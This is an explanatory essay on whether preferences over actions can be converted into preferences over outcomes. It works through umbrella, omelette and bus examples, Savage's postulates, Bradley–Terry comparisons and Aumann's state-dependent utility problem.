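# Can preferences over actions and preferences over outcomes be converted into each other?

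## The two kinds of preference and what converting between them would mean

Researchers in decision theory, ethics and machine learning describe an agent's preferences in two ways. Action-level preferences rank the things the agent might do, such as carrying an umbrella or leaving it at home. Outcome-level preferences put values on the results, such as staying dry or getting wet. The standard theory of rational choice derives a ranking of actions from these values and the agent's beliefs about which action leads to which result. Converting in the other direction means inferring what people value from what they do or approve of, which is an old problem in economics and a newer one in machine learning.

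In 2014, a commenter on a post by the AI researcher Paul Christiano raised the question of whether the two descriptions are interchangeable. Christiano had proposed agents that take whichever action a human overseer would rate highest. The commenter read this as a plan to learn a person's utility function over actions instead of their utility function over outcomes. (A utility function gives each item a number, with higher numbers for preferred items.) The commenter thought the two functions should be transforms of one another, so it seemed odd that a learner with limited resources might do better with utilities for actions, even when its results are judged by utilities for outcomes. The commenter wondered whether there was a theorem about this.

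Christiano accepted the broader point that such a system learns some transform of a person's preferences. But Christiano replied that a utility function over actions is probably uninteresting, because an agent can simply take the action it wants and so never faces a gamble over its own actions. This reply depends on how utilities come to contain more information than a ranking.

### Actions, states, outcomes and lotteries

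The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces the basic terms with the example of a person deciding whether to take an umbrella on a long walk. An action is something the agent can choose to do, here taking the umbrella or leaving it. A state is a way the world might be that the agent does not control, here rain or no rain. An outcome is a result the agent cares about, here being dry with an umbrella to carry, dry with free hands, or wet. The statistician Leonard Savage, whose theorem derives the values of outcomes from preferences over actions, treated an action as a function that assigns an outcome to every state. On that view, leaving the umbrella is the function that assigns "wet" to rain and "dry with free hands" to no rain.

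The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.3, and the agent's utilities are 0.8 for being dry with an umbrella, 1 for being dry with free hands and 0 for being wet. Then:

- carrying the umbrella: 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.8
- leaving it at home: 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.7

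Carrying the umbrella is therefore the better choice. This is the simplest form of the conversion from outcomes to actions, and it needs more than the order of the outcomes, because two sets of utilities that rank the outcomes identically can favor different actions. In the encyclopedia's version of the example, the chance of rain is 0.6. With utilities of 5, 10 and 0 for the same three outcomes, carrying the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4. With utilities of 4, 8 and 2, carrying it has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4.

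Ordinal utilities are numbers that show only the order of preferences. Cardinal utilities also give meaning to the differences between the numbers, and they are usually obtained through lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone who prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. To find where Bangkok lies between the other two, we offer the person a lottery whose prizes are Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the odds until they are indifferent between the lottery and Bangkok. If that happens at a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up the scale, which is 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1 or 4 on a scale from 1 to 5.

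In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved when this procedure works. Their result is a representation theorem, a proof that preferences obeying certain axioms behave as if the agent were maximising some numerical quantity. The axioms require that:

- the agent can compare any two lotteries;
- the comparisons never run in a circle;
- for any three lotteries in order of preference, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the one in between;
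- mixing the same third lottery into two others, in the same proportion, never reverses the preference between them.

An agent that satisfies all four maximises expected utility for some utility function over outcomes. That function is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit.

If an agent ranks action A above B and B above C, scores of 3, 2 and 1 lead it to the same choice from every menu of actions as scores of 300, 2 and 1. The size of the gaps would matter only if the agent had to choose between B for certain and a coin toss between A and C, but an agent that can do A will simply do it. Even an agent that likes to randomise gains nothing by it, because the expected score of a mixture of actions never exceeds the score of the best action in it. The theorem would still yield cardinal utilities for actions if someone asked the agent about imaginary gambles over them, but none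 of the agent's choices would depend on the answers. Its choices depend only on the ordinal ranking, which is why Christiano expected little from the theorem here.

This step loses information. In the umbrella problem, the difference between 0.8 and 0.7 is what the agent gives up by leaving the umbrella at home. An observer who sees the agent pick up the umbrella learns which number is larger, but not by how much.

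### The umbrella example in reverse

Suppose the observer tries to infer the agent's beliefs and values from that choice. The zero point and unit of utility are arbitrary, so the observer can set "wet" at 0 and "dry with free hands" at 1. Two unknowns remain: the chance of rain *p* that the agent has in mind, and the utility *u* of being dry with an umbrella. Leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 1 − *p*, so the observer learns only that *u* is greater than 1 − *p*, which is true of people with very different beliefs and values.

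| Chance of rain (*p*) | Utility of being dry with an umbrella (*u*) | Expected utility of carrying | Expected utility of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Someone who hates umbrellas and expects a downpour makes the same choice as someone who hardly minds them and expects sunshine. If the probability of rain (*p*) and the utility of carrying an umbrella (*u*) can each take any value from 0 to 1, exactly half of all possible pairs are consistent with that choice. We can't even infer how the person ranks the outcomes, since someone who enjoys carrying an umbrella (*u* = 1.2, say) would take it under a cloudless sky.

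Economists call this a problem of identification. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, Rawat (2026) describes identification as the question of whether data can distinguish the true model from alternatives that would have produced the same observations. Further questions can settle the matter in the umbrella case. If the agent is indifferent between being dry with an umbrella and a lottery with a 0.8 chance of "dry with free hands" and a 0.2 chance of "wet", then *u* is 0.8. If the agent is also indifferent between winning a prize if it rains and winning the same prize if a ball drawn from an urn of 100 is one of the 30 red ones, then *p* is 0.3. The bet on rain measures belief only if the prize is worth the same to the agent whether or not it rains, and the agent's choices so far don't guarantee that.

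### Repeated choice

Most of the work in machine learning concerns sequences of choices, and its standard model is the Markov decision process. This consists of states, actions, rewards, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after each action. Here "state" means the agent's current situation, which its own actions help bring about. In the umbrella problem, the state was the weather, which no one could control.

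Suppose a traveller wants to get home from the office. Walking home takes forty minutes. Going to the bus stop takes ten minutes, and after each ten minutes of waiting there, the traveller is home with probability 0.5 and otherwise still at the stop. Walking home from the stop also takes forty minutes. The traveller loses one point for every ten minutes that pass before getting home.

| Term | Meaning | For the traveller |
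|---|---|---|
| Policy | a rule for which action to take in each state | go to the stop, then keep waiting |
| Trajectory | a sequence of states and actions; a short piece of one is a segment | office, go to the stop, stop, wait, stop, wait, home |
| Reward | the score for a single step | −1 for each wait |
| Return | the sum of the rewards along a trajectory | −3 for the trajectory above |
| Value | the expected future return from a state | −2 at the stop, −3 at the office |
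| Q-value | the expected future return after a particular action in a state | −4 for walking from the office, −3 for going to the stop |
| Advantage | the Q-value minus the value | −1 for walking from the office, 0 for going to the stop |

Each wait gives a reward of −1 and leaves the traveller at the stop half the time, so the value *V* of being at the stop satisfies *V* = −1 + 0.5*V*, which gives *V* = −2. Many treatments also shrink later rewards by a discount factor. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, a factor of 0.99 per step makes a reward of 1 worth 0.86 after fifteen steps and 0.84 after seventeen.

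Regret is how much return a segment loses compared with the best available choices, and it equals the negative sum of the advantages under the best policy. It distinguishes bad decisions from bad luck. For example, a traveller who goes to the stop and has to wait three times ends with a return of −4, as does a traveller who walks from the office. The first has a regret of 0 because every choice was right, while the second has a regret of 1.

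Rewards represent preferences over outcomes and Q-values represent preferences over actions, and here each can be converted into the other. To recover a reward from a Q-value, one subtracts the expected value of the next state. For waiting at the stop, this gives −2 − 0.5 × (−2) = −1, the correct reward. This calculation uses the bus's true odds. An observer who believed that each wait gets the traveller home three times in four would compute −2 − 0.25 × (−2) = −1.5 and conclude that the traveller dislikes waiting more than they actually do. The policy alone provides even less information about the rewards, since the traveller would behave the same way if the penalty for every minute were doubled.

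### Noisy comparisons

Learning systems often get their data from people who compare two items and say which is better, and people are not perfectly consistent. The usual description of such data is the Bradley–Terry model. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents it, every item has a hidden score, and the probability that a judge prefers item *i* to item *j* is a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

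P(*i* preferred to *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ))

If two items score 2 and 1, the judge prefers the higher-scoring one 73 per cent of the time. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same figure because only the difference matters. A difference of 3 raises it to 95 per cent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the preference as more reliable when the difference is larger.

Christiano's reply needs qualifying for judges who sometimes err. An agent that always takes the better action reveals only how it ranks the options, but the frequency of a judge's errors also reveals how far apart the options are in value. If a Bradley–Terry judge compared the two umbrella actions by their expected utilities, it would favour carrying the umbrella about 52.5 per cent of the time, and an observer could recover the gap of 0.1 from that frequency without any lottery. This requires a strong assumption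 about the errors, because a careless judge with strong preferences can produce the same frequencies as a careful judge with weak ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the Bradley–Terry model as a local approximation to a more complicated feedback process.

### Four questions about conversion

The commenter's guess that one kind of utility is a transform of the other runs together four separate questions.

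Preferences over outcomes can be converted into preferences over actions, given cardinal utilities and beliefs about how likely each action is to lead to each outcome. Whether the reverse is possible depends largely on how finely one describes outcomes. If an outcome can be an entire history of the universe, including what the agent did, then any ranking of actions can be relabelled as a ranking of outcomes. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* describes von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem as not very interesting for outcomes of that kind. The theorem has more content when outcomes are snapshots of the world at one time, but utilities over snapshots leave out some of what people care about.

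A conversion can exist without being unique. Each row of the umbrella table gives a pair of beliefs and values that would produce the choice, and infinitely many other pairs would produce it too.

The conversion needs extra information, such as the chance of rain in the umbrella problem or the odds of the bus for the traveller. Sometimes it also needs a decision theory, a rule for how the probability of an outcome should depend on the action. The main decision theories agree in the umbrella problem because taking an umbrella neither affects the weather nor gives evidence about it. They disagree when someone has predicted the agent's choice and arranged the prizes accordingly, because the choice is then evidence about the arrangement but cannot change it. Oesterheld (2019) studies agents that maximise a score from an overseer in problems of this kind. If the overseer computes the score from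 the expected utility of outcomes, both the overseer's decision theory and the agent's own affect the result.

A conversion that loses nothing under perfect knowledge may not survive errors or a changed environment, so which function one learns matters only when knowledge is imperfect. Christiano later argued, in *learn policies or goals*, that an agent seeking approval for its actions should do at least as well as one that infers a person's values, because it can infer those values to earn approval and depart from them where it expects the person to object.

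In the umbrella example, either a bare ranking of actions or a wrong utility can lead to the better choice, depending on the chance of rain. Suppose one learner remembers only that the agent prefers carrying the umbrella to leaving it, while another has wrongly settled on *p* = 0.9 and *u* = 0.2, which fits the same choice. If a reliable forecast puts the chance of rain at 0.1, leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.9, against 0.8 for carrying it. The learner with the wrong utility correctly leaves it at home, while the learner with the bare ranking still carries it. If the forecast is 0.5, carrying is better by 0.8 to 0.5, so the bare ranking gives the right action and the learner with the wrong utility loses 0.3 by leaving the umbrella.

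## Savage's theorem, which derives the values of outcomes from preferences over acts

In the umbrella example, separating beliefs from values required lotteries and urns whose odds the agent already accepted. Savage proved in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) that both probabilities and utilities can be derived from a ranking of acts, if the ranking covers enough acts and satisfies certain postulates. The philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed a system with the same aim in 1926, but *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory* (Gaifman and Liu, 2018) credits Savage with making the approach widely known.

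### The omelette

In Savage's example, a cook finds five good eggs already broken into a bowl. A sixth egg, still in its shell, may be good or rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to check it first, or throw it away.

| Act | The egg is good | The egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelette | no omelette, and five good eggs destroyed |
| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelette and a saucer to wash | five-egg omelette and a saucer to wash |
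| Throw it away | five-egg omelette and one good egg wasted | five-egg omelette |

The columns are the states, the cells are the outcomes, and each row is an act in Savage's sense, or a Savage act.

Suppose one cook puts the chance of a good egg at 0.9. On a scale from 0 for no omelette to 1 for a six-egg omelette, this cook values a five-egg omelette at 0.7, and takes off 0.1 for washing a saucer or wasting an egg. The three acts then have expected utilities of 0.9, 0.87 and 0.61. A second cook puts the chance of a good egg at only 0.75 but hates washing up, so takes off 0.2 for the saucer. The expected utilities are then 0.75, 0.725 and 0.625. Both cooks rank the three acts in the same order, so an observer can't tell them apart even from a complete ranking of their options.

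Savage's remedy was to have the agent rank many more acts. The table contains six different outcomes, and there are 36 ways of assigning one of them to each of the two states. The cook can carry out only three of these, but Savage's agent has preferences among all 36.

### The seven postulates

An event is a set of states. An event is null if the agent does not care what an act yields there, which turns out to mean that the agent gives it no chance of happening. Abdellaoui and Wakker (2020), in *Savage for dummies and experts*, set out the first six postulates, which in plain words require that:

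- P1: the agent can compare any two acts, and the comparisons never run in a circle;
- P2: if two acts have the same outcomes in some event, the preference between them does not depend on what those outcomes are;
- P3: putting a better outcome in place of a worse one, in any event that is not null, improves the act;
- P4: which of two events the agent would rather bet on does not depend on the prize;
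- P5: the agent prefers some outcome to some other;
- P6: if the agent prefers one act to another, we can divide the states into finitely many events so unlikely that changing the outcome of either act in any one of them leaves the preference as it was.

P7 concerns acts with infinitely many possible outcomes. If an act is at least as good as every outcome that another act might yield, it must be at least as good as that act, and the same holds with "bad" in place of "good". Abdellaoui and Wakker note that P3 is redundant once P7 is assumed, a result Hartmann published in 2020.

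Savage called P2 the sure-thing principle. Suppose two acts both destroy the eggs if the sixth is rotten, and differ only in what they yield if it is good. P2 requires the cook to keep the same ranking if both acts instead yield a five-egg omelette when the sixth egg is rotten. P6 rules out any outcome so terrible that the agent would refuse even the smallest chance of it.

P3 restricts how one may describe outcomes. Gaifman and Liu (2015), in *Context-Dependent Utilities*, recall another of Savage's examples, in which someone going on a picnic can afford a bathing suit or a tennis racket, but not both. Owning the racket can't count as an outcome, because which item is better to own depends on whether the picnic is near water. Savage therefore described the outcomes as experiences, such as a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a beach with a useless racket while the friends swim.

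### From bets to probabilities and utilities

The construction begins with two simple families of acts, which *Qualitative Decision Theory with Sugeno Integrals* (2013) identifies as crucial. Constant acts yield the same outcome in every state, so the agent's ranking of them is also a ranking of outcomes. Bets are acts with two possible outcomes, and preferences between them reveal the agent's beliefs. Suppose the cook would rather win a prize if the egg is good than win the same prize if a coin lands heads. *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2015) explains that the only possible reason is that the cook thinks a good egg is more likely than heads. P4 ensures that changing the prize would not change this preference.

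A person's preferences among bets therefore rank all events by likelihood, but many assignments of probabilities may fit that ranking, or none. Someone who thinks an egg is more likely to be good than rotten could give its being good any probability above a half. Gaifman and Liu cite a 1959 counterexample with only five states, in which the ranking meets all the usual conditions for comparing likelihoods but no assignment of probabilities matches it.

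P6 removes both problems by guaranteeing events small enough to serve as units of measurement. In Abdellaoui and Wakker's version of the proof, we take a small event and keep finding equally likely events that don't overlap with it or each other, until the remainder is less likely than one unit. Suppose this gives *n* units, and the event *E* is more likely than *k* of them together but no more likely than *k* + 1. The probability of *E* then lies between *k*/(*n* + 1) and (*k* + 1)/*n*. As the units shrink, the two bounds converge to a single number.

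Ten coin tosses, for instance, have 1,024 possible sequences of heads and tails. Suppose both cooks are indifferent about which sequence they bet on. Each sequence then has a probability of 1/1,024 for them, even if nobody has told them that the coin is fair. The first cook would rather bet on the egg being good than on a set of 921 sequences, but would rather bet on a set of 922 than on the egg, so this cook's probability for a good egg is between 0.8994 and 0.9004. Although the second cook ranked the original three acts the same way, this cook is indifferent between betting on the egg and betting on a set of 768 sequences, which gives a probability of exactly 0.75.

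Once Savage had the probabilities, he could treat acts as lotteries and apply von Neumann and Morgenstern's method. The first cook is indifferent between a five-egg omelette for certain and an act that yields a six-egg omelette with probability 0.7 and no omelette otherwise, so the five-egg omelette has a utility of 0.7.

Abdellaoui and Wakker then derive expected utility by substitution. P2 lets us replace any outcome inside a larger act with an equally good gamble between the best and worst outcomes, because the rest of the act makes no difference to the comparison. For the first cook, breaking the egg into a saucer gives a 0.9 chance of an outcome worth 0.9 and a 0.1 chance of one worth 0.6. After both substitutions, the act is as good as a gamble that gives a six-egg omelette with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.87, and no omelette otherwise. The agent then prefers whichever act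 gives the higher probability of the best outcome.

In general, if an act *f* yields outcome *x*ᵢ in event *E*ᵢ, its expected utility is

EU(*f*) = P(*E*₁)*u*(*x*₁) + … + P(*E*ₙ)*u*(*x*ₙ)

and the agent ranks *f* at least as high as *g* exactly when EU(*f*) ≥ EU(*g*). Only one probability function P fits the ranking in this way, and the utility function *u* is unique except for its zero point and unit. (This uniqueness fails if the utility of an outcome can vary with the state.)

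### What the agent has to rank

Savage's theorem converts preferences over acts into preferences over outcomes and also derives the agent's beliefs, but it requires preferences over an enormous number of acts. P6 can hold only if there are infinitely many states. Even with only ten coin tosses, the cook faces 2,048 states, and the number of acts, which are functions from these states to the six outcomes, has 1,594 digits.

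Whether an agent can rank so many acts depends partly on what a preference is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that if preferences are dispositions to choose, an agent automatically has a preference between any two options, because the agent must choose one. If preferences are judgements about which option is better, as most philosophers and decision theorists think, an agent may have no view about some pairs. Treating preferences as dispositions to choose helps little with Savage's larger set of acts, because nobody can offer the cook most of them.

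Some of these acts are impossible. One of the 36 yields a six-egg omelette whether the egg is good or rotten, which would require making a good six-egg omelette from five good eggs and a rotten one. The construction needs such an act to place the six-egg omelette in the ranking of outcomes. Gaifman and Liu give the example of a traveller who chooses to fly. "Arrived by plane at three o'clock" is a possible outcome if the flight leaves, but no act could bring it about if the airline cancels. They accept that an agent can imagine a miracle, but Savage's agent must also rank the miracle against ordinary prospects.

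One can win the same sum of money whether the egg is good or rotten, so we might avoid the problem by writing dollars into the table. A six-egg omelette, for example, would be replaced by the number of dollars the cook regards as equal in value to it. Gaifman and Liu object that it is unclear what this equivalence means for someone who has an omelette to finish. Using money would also give up the main attraction of Savage's theory, its ability to evaluate outcomes other than sums of money.

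The problem extends beyond constant acts. *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty* argues that the set of all acts must include incoherent acts, which assign a state an outcome that contradicts the state's description. It considers three ways of handling these acts and finds that each limits what choice experiments can reveal about beliefs.

Gaifman and Liu's repair keeps only two constant acts, such as winning a small prize whatever happens and winning nothing whatever happens. Two are enough to derive the probabilities, because every bet in that part of the construction can use the same two prizes. The utility of any other outcome then comes from an act that yields it only where it is possible, so nobody has to imagine a six-egg omelette made with a rotten egg. Suppose the first cook is indifferent between getting a six-egg omelette if the egg is good and nothing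 if it is rotten, and getting the small prize if an event of probability 0.45 occurs and nothing otherwise. Dividing 0.45 by the 0.9 chance of a good egg gives the omelette a utility of 0.5, on a scale where the small prize is worth 1 and winning nothing is worth 0.

This leaves nine acts instead of 36, because three of the outcomes in the original table are possible if the egg is good and the other three if it is rotten. One of these acts yields a six-egg omelette with no saucer to wash if the egg is good, and a five-egg omelette if it is rotten. The cook can't perform this act without knowing whether the egg is good, but could easily imagine being told.

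The repair has two drawbacks. First, it assigns utilities to outcomes in a given event, so the same outcome may have different utilities in different events. Two acts that offer the same outcomes with the same probabilities therefore need not be equally good, as they always are in Savage's theory. Second, the theorem no longer covers acts with a continuous range of outcomes. Gaifman and Liu consider this a small loss, since real decisions involve a finite number of options and outcomes. The repaired theory still needs the rich set of events that P6 requires, and it still measures belief using two prizes that it assumes have the same value in every state.

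### What counts as a state

Savage took the states as given and admitted that he could not formulate general rules for choosing them. Grabiszewski (2016), in *On the Rejectability of the Subjective Expected Utility Theory*, shows why this choice matters. Suppose an agent has a complete and consistent ranking of finitely many acts, including a constant act for each outcome. Suppose also that the agent ranks any act whose possible outcomes are not all equally good strictly between the best and the worst of those outcomes. Grabiszewski proves that the agent then maximises expected utility for some set of states and some probability function over it.

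The proof first gives each act a number that reflects its place in the ranking, and gives each outcome the number of the constant act that yields it. If an act ranks between its best and worst outcomes, its number lies between theirs, so the outcomes can be assigned probabilities that make their average number equal the act's. Each new state lists the outcome of every act. Grabiszewski treats the acts' outcomes as independent and multiplies their probabilities to get the probability of each state.

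He applies this to Daniel Ellsberg's experiment, a standard counterexample to expected utility. An urn contains one red ball and two others, each of which is green or blue. People typically prefer a bet on red to one on green, but prefer a bet on "green or blue" to one on "red or blue". The first preference implies that red is more likely than green. The second implies the reverse, since blue wins either way. If the only states are the three colours, no probabilities fit both choices.

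Grabiszewski's construction replaces the three colours with sixteen states, one for every combination of wins and losses among the four bets. Thirteen of them are absurd, such as one in which the ball counts as both red and green. In his first version the three sensible states have a combined probability of only about 0.18, but he shows that a single absurd state with a tiny probability is enough. Suppose each colour has a probability of 0.33, and there is a 0.01 chance that the bet on red and the bet on "green or blue" both win. The bet on red then wins with probability 0.34 and the bet on green with 0.33, while "green or blue" wins with 0.67 and "red or blue" with 0.66. In each pair, people choose the bet that is more likely to win. Grabiszewski suggests that the extra state may stand for the chance that the person has misunderstood the problem or miscalculated.

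The construction fails when someone ranks an act above its own best outcome. For example, someone may prefer a holiday in Hawaii, which could turn out good or bad, to one in Georgia that is certain to be good, perhaps because they want to find out what Hawaii is like. One could repair the construction by counting the discovery as part of the outcome, but Grabiszewski keeps the outcomes fixed and changes only the states. A larger experiment could test whether people give the absurd state any weight by offering them bets on it. Without such a test, many different sets of states and probabilities fit the same choices, so we lose the uniqueness that made Savage's conversion useful.

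In *Constructive Decision Theory*, Blume, Easley and Halpern (2021) take Grabiszewski's result to mean that the empirical content of expected utility comes from the meaning of the states and outcomes. They therefore build both from the language in which the decision maker thinks about the problem. The objects of choice are short instructions that combine statements about the world with basic actions, such as "if the price is below $600, buy 100 shares, else buy none". If preferences among these instructions obey suitable axioms, there are states, outcomes, probabilities and utilities for which the decision maker maximises expected utility. The axioms do not require the decision maker to compare every pair of instructions.

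Blume and colleagues discuss a 1982 experiment in which people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Some read that 90 of 100 patients live through surgery and 34 are alive after five years, while all 100 live through radiation treatment and 22 are alive after five years. Others read the same figures as numbers of deaths. Radiation was chosen by 18 per cent of those who read about survival and 44 per cent of those who read about deaths. An analyst who treats "90 live" and "10 die" as one event has to conclude that people's preferences are inconsistent. Blume and colleagues treat the two phrases as describing the same event only if the decision maker recognises that they do. Someone who does not make the connection can choose differently and still maximise expected utility over their own states.

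This approach makes expected utility harder to refute, and Blume and colleagues suggest adding axioms to get sharper predictions. The conversion is also more ambitious than Savage's, because the observer must infer from the agent's preferences which outcomes the agent distinguishes, as well as how much each is worth.

### Whether the numbers describe the agent's mind

Even if the states are agreed and the ranking is complete, P and *u* may not be what the agent actually believes and wants. Savage's theorem derives them from a ranking of acts, but as Gaifman and Liu point out, a cook does not begin with such a ranking and derive beliefs from it. The cook thinks about how likely the egg is to be good and how annoying the saucer would be, and forms a preference from these.

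Savage's theorem proves that we can represent someone as having certain probabilities and utilities, but this does not establish that the person actually has those beliefs and desires. Meacham and Weisberg's *Rejecting Representationalism* gives the example of a cash machine, which we can represent as a human bank teller who never tires. Meacham and Weisberg also imagine that Sherlock Holmes acquires the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but keeps all his old preferences among acts. Savage's construction would assign Holmes the same probabilities and utilities as before, even though they would no longer match his beliefs and desires.

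Measures of belief other than the probability function also fit the agent's preferences. Elliott (2017), in *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction*, stresses that P is unique only if we assume that beliefs are probabilities and that the agent combines them with utilities by Savage's formula. Meacham and Weisberg give an alternative that replaces every probability *p* below 1 with 1/(1 − *p*) − 2. The first cook's belief that the egg is good scores 8 instead of 0.9, and the belief that it is rotten scores about −0.9 instead of 0.1. These scores rank events in the same order as the probabilities do, but they break the rules of probability. An agent who held them and converted them back to probabilities before weighing the utilities would make the same choices.

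Lyle Zynda responded to this problem in 2000 by arguing that the two sets of numbers are different notations for one state of mind. On this view, it is a fact about the cook that a good egg seems more likely than a rotten one, but 0.9 is only one way to write this down. Meacham and Weisberg object that if only the order is real, we can no longer say that someone finds one thing much more likely than another, or that one person is more confident of something than another. Such differences seem to explain, for instance, why people decide quickly when one bet is obviously better and hesitate when two are close.

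Elliott adds that P covers only part of what people believe, because it assigns probabilities only to events. The cook surely has some opinion about how likely an omelette for dinner is, but P assigns this no probability, because it depends on what the cook does as well as on the egg. The Jeffrey–Bolker theory, which doesn't separate acts from states, does assign probabilities to such things.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* grants that an agent's preferences might satisfy Savage's axioms but be quite unconnected to what the agent believes and wants. It argues that the best explanation of such preferences is still that the agent has roughly the beliefs and desires that the theorem assigns. For example, Holmes could come to have Moriarty's mind, but it would be an extraordinary coincidence if he still preferred exactly what the old Holmes preferred.

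This is a good reply for agents who satisfy the postulates, but real people often do not. Meacham and Weisberg cite experiments in which people violate P2 and even prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. They also note that many people will drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill but not on a $2,295 computer. Theories that allow for such patterns predict human choices better than expected utility theory does, so an inference to the best explanation of actual people's choices may favour one of those theories. If we defined beliefs and desires as whatever numbers the theorem yields, people who violate the postulates would have neither. Everyone else would maximise expected utility by definition, so decision theory could not be used to advise anyone.

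Every representation that fits the ranking puts the acts in the same order, so the disagreement doesn't affect predictions of choices among those acts. It matters when the agent learns something new. If the first cook hears that the egg is three weeks old, an observer who takes 0.9 to be the cook's real degree of belief can use the rules of probability to work out how far it should fall. Holmes with Moriarty's beliefs might draw a quite different conclusion from the same clue, and the observer could not have predicted this from Holmes's earlier preferences.

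## Aumann's letter about a sick wife, and utility that depends on the state

Savage's method measures belief by offering the same prize on different events, so it works only if the prize is worth the same whichever event occurs. On 8 January 1971 the mathematician Robert Aumann wrote to Savage about a case in which the prize's worth depends on the event. The economist Jacques Drèze printed the letter and Savage's reply in a book of essays in 1987.

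Aumann imagined a man who loves his wife so much that his life would be less worth living without her. She falls ill and needs a routine but dangerous operation to survive. Someone offers the man a choice between winning $100 if she lives and winning $100 if a coin lands heads. As Karni, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2022) recount in *David Schmeidler's contributions to decision theory*, the man may think her chances are exactly even and still prefer to bet on her survival, because $100 would be "somehow worthless" to him if she died, and he could win the coin bet even then. Using Savage's method, we would conclude from his choice that he thinks she will probably live.

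Aumann argued that nothing in the case is an outcome in Savage's sense, because nothing in it has a value independent of the state.

### Savage's reply

Savage answered that an outcome includes whether the wife survives as well as the sum of money. "$100 and she has survived" and "$100 and she has died" are therefore different outcomes and can have different utilities. He had treated the picnic the same way, by describing outcomes as experiences instead of possessions.

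Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, raises two objections. First, the new outcomes create additional impossible acts like the six-egg omelette made with a rotten egg, such as one that yields "$100 and she has survived" even if she dies. Second, Savage's description rules out state-dependent utility in advance. Economists who study health insurance commonly assume that the value of money depends on a person's health, and a theory of choice should be able to express that assumption.

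Savage was surely right about what the man cares about, but his reply makes the man's beliefs harder to measure. A bet on the wife's survival has the prize "$100 and she has survived", while a bet on her death has the prize "$100 and she has died". Because the prizes differ, we can no longer tell from the man's preference between the bets which event he thinks more likely. Offering the same prize on both events would require an impossible act, such as one that yields "$100 and she has survived" when she has died.

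### Four husbands

Baccelli calls the man Mr Smith and describes four ways he might react to his wife's death. In each, $*x* has utility *x* for him if she lives.

| Mr Smith if she dies | Utility of $*x* if she dies | His probability that she dies | What Savage's method finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | √*x* | 1/2 | the likelier event depends on the prize |
| Ascetic | −*x* | 1/3 | her death is less likely than an impossible event |
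| Devastated | the same for every *x* | 1/2 | her death has probability 0 |
| Downhearted | *x*/2 | 1/2 | her death has probability 1/3 |

The cautious husband violates P4, the postulate that the prize should not affect which event someone would rather bet on. Suppose he can bet on his wife's death, or on an event that has probability 0.1 and can happen only if she lives. With a prize of $100, the bet on the unlikely event has an expected utility of 0.1 × 100 = 10, and the bet on her death has 0.5 × √100 = 5. With a prize of $9, the expected utilities are 0.9 and 1.5, so he switches to the bet on her death.

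If his wife died, the ascetic husband would give up all worldly concerns and would rather not have the money. For him, a bet on her death is therefore worse than a bet that can't be won. He violates P3 because he prefers more money overall but less money if she dies.

In these two cases an observer can at least see that something is wrong. But the devastated and downhearted husbands satisfy all of Savage's postulates. To the downhearted husband, a bet that pays $100 if his wife survives is worth 50, and one that pays $100 if she dies is worth 25, as if he valued money equally in both states and thought her survival twice as likely as her death.

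### Why many pairs of beliefs and utilities fit

The downhearted husband is an instance of a general result. Let *p*(*s*) be the probability of state *s*, and let *q*(*s*) be any other positive probabilities that sum to 1. For every outcome *x*,

*p*(*s*) × *u*(*x*) = *q*(*s*) × [*p*(*s*)/*q*(*s*)] *u*(*x*)

If we replace *p* with *q* and multiply the utilities in each state by *p*(*s*)/*q*(*s*), every act keeps the same expected utility. Suppose an agent gives two states probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5. We can change these to 0.8 and 0.2 if we also change the utility function from *u* to 0.625*u* in the first state and 2.5*u* in the second. Take an act whose outcomes have utilities of 100 and 40:

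- with the original numbers: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40 = 70
- with the new numbers: 0.8 × 62.5 + 0.2 × 100 = 70

Wakker and Zank (1999) explain in *State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space* that when utility depends on the state, only the product of probability and utility affects choice. Choices alone therefore can't separate the two. Someone who infers rewards from behaviour faces a similar ambiguity.

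This is consistent with Savage's theorem, which establishes a unique probability function only among descriptions in which utility does not depend on the state. His postulates do not imply that utility is independent of the state, and no further condition on preferences among acts could imply it, because the two descriptions produce the same preferences. Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, therefore calls it a convention that a constant act has constant utility.

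Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, points out that we could attribute the same beliefs to everyone who satisfies the postulates. One of the two cooks gave the sixth egg a 0.9 chance of being good, and the other gave it 0.75. We could say instead that both gave it an even chance, and that they chose differently because they care different amounts about omelettes when the egg is good.

Choices don't show which states an agent thinks impossible either, because an agent who thinks a state impossible makes the same choices as one who thinks it likely but wouldn't care what happened in it. If the agent cares which outcome an act yields in some state, we can infer only that the state's probability is above zero.

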